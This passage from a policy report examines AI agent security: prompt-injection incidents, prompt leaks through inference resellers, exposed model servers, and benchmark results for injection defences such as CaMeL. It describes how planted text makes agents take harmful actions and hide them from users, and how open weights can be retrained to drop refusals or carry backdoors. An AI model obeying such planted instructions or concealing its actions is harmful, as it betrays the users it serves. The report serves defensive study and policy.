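Cline had the best opportunity to stop the attack, since it chose the permissions, received the warning and controlled the credentials. But each of the others could also have stopped it or limited the damage. The last column gives a general reading of the law because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the incident.

| Party | What it could have done | Legal duty in February 2026 |
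|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as model developer and maker of the GitHub tool | Refuse to run the tool with both public access and a command line | EU duties on general-purpose models did not extend to a customer's workflow settings |
| Cline, as maker of the coding tool | Remove the command line, answer Khan's report, revoke the right token | Probably no specific duty to fix a reported flaw, though contracts and consumer law could apply |
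| GitHub, as code host | Keep release jobs from loading files that publicly triggered jobs can alter | Probably no specific duty to separate them |
| npm, as package registry | Show every working token, and turn off token publishing once a project adopts trusted publishing | Probably no specific duty to do either |
| Users | Delay updates and block commands during installation | Usually none, though an employer may have to protect personal data on its machines |

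Anthropic's documentation page *Security* (2025) described opening the tool to outsiders as a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions. This warning was in place a month before Cline set up a workflow that did not follow it. Anthropic's default was safe, but a warning offers little protection when a project can override the default with one setting and still give the model a command line.

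The tool also had its own flaws. Microsoft (2026) found that the tool's file-reading function lacked a protection that Anthropic had applied to commands, so an injected instruction could expose the project's Anthropic key and perhaps other credentials. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports further vulnerabilities, which Anthropic scored at 7.8 out of 10, and says attackers had exploited some variants before disclosure. A project could not have fixed these flaws itself, even if it had followed all of Anthropic's advice.

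Neither Khan nor Rizwan mentions any legal duty to act on the January report. Khan points out that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard, while messages to its security inbox went unanswered. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of commercial software to handle reported vulnerabilities, but its duties did not yet apply in February 2026. The main pressure on Cline to respond during the 39 days between the private and public reports was therefore the prospect that Khan would publish.

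## Leaking inference services, exposed servers and open weights

In the Copilot and Cline cases, an outsider had to get text into a model's input. A thief can also steal text on its way to a model, and the model's resistance to hidden instructions does nothing to prevent this. Most customers send each prompt to a company that runs the large model for them, and an agent's prompts may include source code, customer records or passwords.

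### The route from customer to host

Any company with suitable machines can host an open-weight model, so several inference providers may offer the same one at different prices. A small firm that wants its coding assistant to use such a model might therefore sign up with an *aggregator* such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through one interface and passes each to a provider. Other requests go through a marketplace of resellers, where the seller with the lowest price gets the request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A reseller may own no machines and pass the request to a host, which may pass it on to the model's developer.

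Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between companies, but each company has to decrypt it before passing it on. So every company on the route can read the whole prompt and the whole answer.

Customers can ask for *zero data retention*, a promise that the provider will not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. On OpenRouter, a customer can turn this on for a request, which limits it to providers that OpenRouter has listed as eligible. Another setting excludes providers that may store data, but it is off by default. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on prompts, not those that keep them for other reasons.

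These settings mainly control where the request goes first. The customer has a contract with the aggregator but usually none with the host, and may not know which company the host is. If the host forwards the request to another company, that company may never have agreed to honor the settings. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes HD Moore, who tested such routes in 2026, as concluding that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Zero retention is a promise not to store requests, so it does not stop a thief already inside the host's systems from copying them as they arrive.

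### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Moore (2026) published the results of his team's experiment in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November. Moore created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security, and is chief research officer at Dragos. Dragos sells security monitoring and incident response, so it could gain from alarm about suppliers.

From July to November the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained *canaries*, fake secrets that existed nowhere else, such as web addresses and keys to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, explains that the team sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If anyone later opened the address or tried the key, the team knew which request had leaked. The team also used error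 messages and image downloads to trace the companies that requests passed through. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

The most serious finding was theft from at least three hosting companies. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post that quotes Moore's report, dates the earliest case to mid-July and says none of the three companies knew about its breach until the team told them. In the largest case, in late October, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of these keys had been in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so the thieves must have been copying requests as they came in. They often tried the keys within hours, searched the account for files and stored passwords, and attempted to create their own users. In two of the three cases,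 some of the stolen requests had asked for zero retention. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Cybernews considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

Moore's team also caught resellers reading prompts. This required no break-in, because sellers on one marketplace could switch on request logging. The team identified the leaking routes by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and seeing which secrets somebody used. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the team's test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos has not named the marketplace.

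Finally, some providers seemed to ignore privacy settings. Systems at one Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. The marking clearly gave little protection, but it probably didn't attract attention either, since marked requests may just have taken different routes. Requests sent through some American hosts that resold the lab's models set off the same visits.

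An automatic scanner can open a link without anyone reading the prompt around it, so these visits alone do not prove that the lab's staff saw customers' text. Two details are harder to explain by automatic scanning. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team sent it, and that several devices opened afterwards. Cybernews reports that one link appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

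The method detects only people who use the keys they find. It would have missed someone who copied a firm's source code without using the keys, so the true number of breached hosts could be higher than three. But Techno-Science points out that the experiment does not show that all AI providers leak.

### The companies' explanations

The companies' own admissions confirm the findings better than the press coverage, nearly all of which repeats Moore. On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

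ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. This may be right, but OpenRouter had not named the providers by 1 December, and Network Security Magazine found nothing in Moore's report linking these three companies' disclosures to the removals. The table gives ENTER.CO's summary of what the three disclosed, followed by a notice from MiniMax, a Chinese developer that also hosts its own models.

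| Company | What it disclosed | Would zero retention, properly applied, have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July | Yes, because the outsider took stored prompts |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Not much, because the attacker was on a working server |
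| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November | Only if MiniMax had applied it too |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring copied web addresses out of some requests, logged them and opened some of them | Partly, because the system could open an address without keeping it |

MiniMax's explanation is much more innocent than theft, and it is plausible, since security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous. The company said it had switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the logged addresses. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. But many private documents are protected only by a secret web address, so whoever opens the link can read the document. The explanation also doesn't account for the link in the company chat, though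 Cybernews does not name the company.

### Keeping prompts private

The hosts were best placed to prevent the thefts. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* finds that many risks to AI data are risks to data in general, and that established practices such as access controls, monitoring and encryption could reduce them. A leaked GitHub credential and a compromised server are both risks of this kind.

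The aggregator can check whether providers keep their promises. OpenRouter says it is adapting Moore's method to test providers continuously, and that an endpoint must pass validation before it regains zero-retention status. This is probably the most useful change to come out of the affair, because previously a provider could break its promise with little chance of being caught.

Customers are in a weaker position. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, they may lack the contractual leverage and technical visibility to influence companies further up the chain, while each supplier can reasonably say that it is only one link. A customer can still keep passwords out of prompts, choose hosts by name and plant its own canaries. Moore also recommends dealing directly with a large provider, which shortens the route, but his tests recorded large American providers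 returning to open links too.

A rule aimed at model development would not have prevented any of this. A reviewer could have tested the DeepSeek model for months without learning anything about Phala's server. MiniMax trains its own models, but it opened the links because of its security monitoring, not because of anything it did in training.

A law can regulate the host directly. Article 11 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI forbids service providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user or unlawfully sharing users' prompts with others. But according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not protect a European firm whose prompts a reseller had sent there. That firm would have to rely on its contracts, on data protection law at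 home, or on a consumer-protection agency that treated a broken privacy promise as deception.

### Model servers without a lock

A firm can avoid all of these companies by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Free programs such as Ollama make this fairly easy. They download a model, load it and answer requests from other software. If the owner lets the server accept requests from the whole internet without a login, strangers can use it too.

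Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, tried to count the LLM servers exposed to the internet. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for standard port numbers, page titles and other traces of 15 popular tools for running LLMs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, 155,423 of them running Ollama. Over 40% of the services accepted unencrypted connections, so anyone on the network path could read the traffic.

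A service that is visible on the internet may still require a login, so the researchers sampled services for 13 of the tools and sent requests without logging in. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 answered (80%). The rate was also about 80% for Llamafile, but they had found only 39 Llamafile servers in the world. Rates for most other tools were far lower, such as 14% for Jupyter notebooks, 3% for vLLM and under 1% for Open WebUI. Scaling each sample up to the tool's full count suggests that roughly 133,000 services would have answered without a login and that about 94% of them ran Ollama, although the paper describes the problem as one across the whole field.

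The total also needs some caution because it includes tools with many other uses, such as Jupyter, a programming notebook. Some of the services are near-duplicates, including 6,206 under one domain name that ran on two internet addresses, so there must be far fewer careless owners than exposed services.

About 57% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to strangers' requests to generate text, so an outsider could probably have used their computing power for free. A larger share would list their installed models (the paper gives 75% in one place and 71% in another), and 28% responded to the command that deletes a model. This is a nuisance on a hobbyist's spare computer, but it matters much more on a machine that holds a firm's documents. Open WebUI, the only tool tested that had functions for searching a document collection, did not respond when strangers tried to use them. But the researchers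 did not test AnythingLLM, which also connects models to collections of documents and accounted for 3,766 of the services.

The count is now 20 months old, and more recent work describes the search for open servers but doesn't repeat the count. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found that question in the logs of his *honeypot*, a decoy machine that records what intruders try. He thinks the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to attack. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI Live Campaigns Mapping the Internet's Exposed LLM Backends* describes the usual sequence, in which the scanner checks that a server is running, requests a list of its models, and then tests what they can do. The scanner doesn't need to break in, because the server is built to answer such requests. The number of possible targets may well have grown. Wiz, which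 sells cloud security, reports in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that 63% of cloud environments now contain self-hosted models.

The server's owner can fix this in minutes by requiring a login or blocking outside connections. The software's maker could do more good by having the software refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password. The gap between Ollama and the other tools suggests that such design choices matter, but the comparison is imperfect because some of the others may have exposed only a web page, not the model behind it. Cloud companies could also warn their customers, and Amazon alone hosted 88,257 of the services. A duty to test models before release would not fix the problem, because the model's developer has no part in any of these measures.

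### After the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights lets a firm run the model privately. However, the developer cannot filter requests to the downloaded copies, ban abusive users or quickly replace a faulty version, all of which it could do if it hosted the model itself.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also change the model. A model refuses dangerous requests because later rounds of training taught it to, and further training can undo this. Someone can train the model on examples of it complying with requests it would normally refuse, until it rarely refuses. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already has the underlying knowledge. Hou and colleagues note that models on Ollama servers are often labeled "uncensored", a common name for copies altered to refuse less. The label doesn't show how well the alteration worked or what the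 copies can do.

The developer cannot recall these copies. Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once, but a corrected open-weight model reaches only those who install it. Whether people install it depends a good deal on whom the fault harms. A firm has good reason to update a model that too readily follows instructions hidden in emails, but a fraudster who uses a model to write those emails has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

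Updating a model can be hard even for the firm. Many firms train an *adapter*, a small add-on that adjusts a model to their work. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link* (an opinion article from October 2026) points out that an adapter fits only the exact version it was trained on. Replacing the model therefore means retraining the adapter and retesting the product.

Someone other than the developer may also have altered downloaded weights. SC Media describes PoisonGPT, a model that researchers designed to give false answers to particular prompts but that otherwise behaved normally and passed standard benchmarks. With conventional software, an auditor can often rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches. Business Today explains that this fails for models, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. If the developer has published a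 fingerprint, a user can compare the download with it. That would expose a substituted file, but not a backdoor that entered through the original training data.

Running an open-weight model on a firm's own computer offers the most complete protection from the leaks that Moore found, because no outside company receives the prompts. Taiwan's government makes a similar distinction in its guidelines, which bar staff from giving confidential information to generative AI but allow agencies some use of models on their own premises once they have confirmed that the environment is secure. But the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Moore thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

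Self-hosting also requires competence, as the exposed Ollama servers show. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, who runs the security vendor Zentera Systems, calls it a great step for keeping data away from outside services but a "false comfort" for anyone who thinks it solves the security problem, because the firm's own staff must then do all the operational work.

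Open weights also make customers less dependent on any one company. A firm can keep using the version it tested, or move the same model to another host if its current one proves careless. Users of a hosted model must accept the provider's changes sooner or later. Business Today cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. That result is from an early version of an old model, but providers can still change hosted models in ways that break a customer's product.

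Open weights also benefit outside researchers, who can repeat each other's tests on an identical model, study its internal workings and try to break it without asking permission. With a hosted model, they can usually only send prompts, and the provider may change the model between tests. This scrutiny is good at finding faults but can't prove that none remain, because nobody can yet determine a model's behaviour from its weights.

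Whether these advantages outweigh the risks depends on the harm in question. A hospital worried about leaked records is probably safer with a well-run local model than with a chain of resellers. If the concern is criminals using a very capable model, publishing the weights is clearly worse than hosting the model, because only a host could cut off their access.

A rule for developers can affect that second risk only before the weights are published. The 2023 US executive order on AI directed officials to study whether governments should restrict the release of powerful weights. Testers reviewing an open-weight model before release would need to train away its safeguards and test that version too, since someone is likely to do the same soon after release. After release, a download site can remove a tampered copy and an inference provider can refuse to host an altered model, but neither can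 act on a copy on someone's own computer.

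## What defences against agent hijacking achieve in tests

A law can usefully require only what engineers can deliver. Engineers know how to lock a model server or protect a password, but indirect prompt injection is harder to defend against because language models process instructions and data as one stream. Since 2024, researchers have tested many defences against it, often calling it *agent hijacking*, and the results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

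### AgentDojo and the jump from 11% to 81%

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Across them there are 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, in which an agent works on the task while exposed to planted text meant to make it carry out the attacker's goal.

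A program then inspects the mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model for this check because planted text could fool that model too. *Utility* is the share of the 97 tasks that an agent completes when nobody attacks it. The *attack success rate* is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

In a 2024 test by Debenedetti and colleagues, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks, and attacks against them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. However, the attacks were generic, and the team warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They therefore let other researchers add new attacks to the test.

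In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some office tasks to develop attacks specifically for this model, and tested them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

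Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% mostly reflected how weak the older attacks were. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target's system.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaking and others against prompt injection. In the original published results, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used *adaptive* attackers, who study a defence, change their approach to suit it and keep trying. These attackers had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

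| Kind of defence | How it works | Examples of attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers show the model which text to trust | Above 95% for two methods, against as little as 1% with AgentDojo's standard attacks |
| Training | The model practises on examples of attacks | 96% for one method that had reported 2% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
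| Hidden checks | A secret test reveals whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% for one method, 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

One of the two prompting methods was Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses to mark outside text. The rates mostly give the share of tasks for which the attacker eventually found an attack that worked, so they do not show how often a single attempt would succeed. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

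These attackers had more computing power than a stranger sending an email would have, and in the filter tests their software had access to the filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a certificate showing that a product had passed a fixed list of known attacks would be very weak evidence of security, because most of these defences had already passed such a test.

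### A competition with 13 models

A larger test came from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants wrote text that an agent would come across in its work, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, not reveal this to the user in its final answer.

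CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that all 13 models failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and against Gemini in all 37. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, though fewer counted as successes because participants also had to hide the attack.

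The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. The competition did not test attackers who adapt their messages over several exchanges with an agent.

The organisers later tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded on Opus. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that many models share a weakness, and the paper calls for defences in the surrounding system as well as better training. Still, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the worst model as on the best, so an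 integrator can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a more resistant model.

### How small risks add up

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

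With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For the total risk over 100 attempts to be only 1%, each attempt's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is only approximately true. Three published tests measured the success rate over repeated attempts directly, and the last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

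| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five attacker's goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Agent operating a screen, Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Nearly 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The formula overestimates the risk in all three tests, probably because some cases fail quickly while others resist nearly every attempt, so the average rises fast at first and then levels off.

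The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, as CAISI's red team showed, and can reuse a successful message against thousands of other customers. The formula can overestimate the risk if a defender notices repeated attempts and blocks the sender. It is most useful for showing why a 1% success rate is not reassuring, and measured rates should replace it wherever they exist.

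### Results for 2026 models

Developers now publish injection results in *system cards*, their reports on how a new model performed in tests. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that results in one setting can be a poor guide to another. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

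OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates direct attacks, which someone types into the chat, from indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks rarely succeeded but indirect attacks succeeded more often. The result for indirect attacks is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

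The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

This is real progress, but the evidence does not fully support the headline claim. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could quite easily produce no successes. Real attackers also look for cases that a test left out. Developers reported most of these results themselves, and the tests differ too much to rank one company's models against another's.

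Safeguards around a model also help. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic considered even 1% a meaningful risk and wrote that no browser agent was immune.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is designed to limit what can happen if planted text fools a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

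1. **Planning.** A *privileged* model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. The email cannot add a step to this plan because the plan is finished before any model reads the email.
2. **Running the plan.** An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the steps. It fetches the email and tags its contents with where they came from and who may read them.
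3. **Reading.** A second, *quarantined* model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can make it return the wrong address but cannot make it send anything.
4. **Tracking.** The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. **Checking.** Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it applies a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be someone the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

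Willison had proposed the two separate models in 2023. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that an attacker could still swap Bob's address for another, and added the tags and policies to prevent this. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

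The same design would probably have stopped the Cline attack at the start, because a plan for labelling a bug report does not need to include running a command. Its effect on EchoLeak is less clear. The data left through an image in Copilot's answer, so CaMeL would have helped only if Microsoft had written a policy that treated loading an outside image as sending data.

### What CaMeL costs

DeepMind's paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a much larger drop in completed tasks, using an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59.

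Differences in models and set-up may explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the integrator has to supply a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information, which an ordinary agent can get by looking at the output. The paper describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job.

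CaMeL also uses more computing power than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. In tests with small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 without a defence. In those tests, 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

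Someone must also write the policies and keep them up to date. Strict policies make the assistant ask for approval often, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think through security policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the burden of approvals and finds that an agent can reduce it by considering the policies when it plans.

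CaMeL also applies its policies to one action at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeL may also detect only at the last step that a plan breaks a policy, after the agent has done all the earlier work. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the complete plan before the agent starts.

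A fixed plan works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. This is a problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write many possible branches in advance. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker could not add a new step, but could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan.

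CaMeL protects actions better than it protects information. A malicious email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and a user who believes it may then take a harmful action themselves. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the design's gaps, along with misplaced trust in the user's initial request and leaks through indirect signals such as timing.

### Requirements that an inspector could test

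Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who conclude, much as CaMeL's designers did, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences. An inspector can test many of the controls this requires without predicting every sentence an attacker might write.

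| Requirement | How to test it on a mailbox assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Try to send mail or open another mailbox through the assistant's account | The attacker misuses a permission that the assistant needs |
| Logging | Carry out a known series of actions and compare it with the log | Nobody reads the log, or the damage comes first |
| Confirmation | Try to send a message without the user's approval | The user approves without reading |
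| Separation of planning and reading | Plant instructions in an email and check that they cannot add steps to the plan | False information leads to a bad result within the plan |

These tests are imperfect. Dziemian and colleagues note, for instance, that agents' logs are often too long and complex for people to check effectively. But when a control fails a test, the integrator can usually find the fault and fix it.

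No finite number of failed attacks can prove that an agent is immune to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its alignment tests, where observing no failures does not establish that the system will be reliable in other settings. A law that required immunity would either ban most useful agents or encourage companies to claim immunity based on an easy test.

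A law could instead require developers and integrators to commission adaptive attacks on the finished product and publish the results. To be useful, the results would have to include the attacks' success rate per attempt and per task, the number of attempts, what the attackers knew and which safeguards were on. Integrators would need to repeat the tests when they changed the model, its tools or its permissions. The results would help buyers compare products, but even a product with a very low attack success rate would still need limited permissions and a confirmation step before any action that could cause serious harm or couldn't be undone.

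## Executive Order 14110 and the limits of rules aimed at development

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first broad federal rules for powerful AI models in the United States. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's main duty on private companies fell on developers of very large models, so it is a good test of whether rules aimed at development can reach failures like those in Copilot, Cline's release system and the leaking inference providers.

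### What a president can order

An *executive order* is a written directive from the president, mostly to the departments and agencies he controls. An order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service. That power can come from Article II of the Constitution, which puts him in charge of the executive branch, or from a law passed by Congress.

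Presidents can therefore direct agencies to write guidance, study a risk or check their own systems. They can also set terms for the systems that agencies use and buy, which influences companies that want to sell to the government. They can use powers over private companies that Congress has already granted, but they cannot create new powers or spend money that Congress has not approved. For example, Biden could have barred federal agencies' email assistants from sending mail, but he would have needed a law that allowed him to do the same for a private firm's assistant.

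Courts can strike down an executive order, even one about government purchasing. Richards cites a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court invalidated an order that barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers.

An executive order stays in force after its author leaves office, but the next president can revoke it at any time by signing another. Richards traces a rule about union notices in federal contracts, which George H. W. Bush introduced in 1992, Clinton revoked in 1993, George W. Bush brought back in 2001 and Obama revoked again in 2009. Agency actions under an order may last longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS* explains that a new president can have agencies withdraw guidance at once, while repealing a regulation takes time because agencies must follow set procedures. The same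 limits apply to Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026.

### The reporting duty for large models

Section 4.2 of Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a *dual-use foundation model*. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyber attacks. The reports had to cover:

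- the company's training activities and plans, and how it protected the training process from tampering
- who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did in response.

A company can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before the model exists, but nobody can measure the model's danger that early. Until Commerce chose other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

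Biden's power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two parts of the act. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and, under a much less tested provision, make them accept contracts. Title VII lets the government collect information, and Biden's order used only that power. It let Commerce make a developer answer questions, but not change a model, delay a release or limit what customers connected to the model.

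The information power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce explained the connection to AI when it proposed detailed reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software already used AI and would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products, so the government had to know which models were reliable and secure enough for this use.

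The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls this use of the Act an overreach, and Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans made the same complaint. The complaint has some merit, since a power to survey the defence industry is an odd basis for permanent safety reporting on general-purpose software. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

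If a future president wanted to revive the duty, success would depend on the wording of a new AI order, on how powers under the Act are delegated, and on whether the Act is still in force. A 2012 executive order gave Commerce its powers under the Act, and Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) reports that Trump clarified parts of that order with another in March 2026. Congress must also renew the Act regularly. According to Rozenshtein, the latest extension as of February 2026 ran through September.

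### Infrastructure, open weights and federal use

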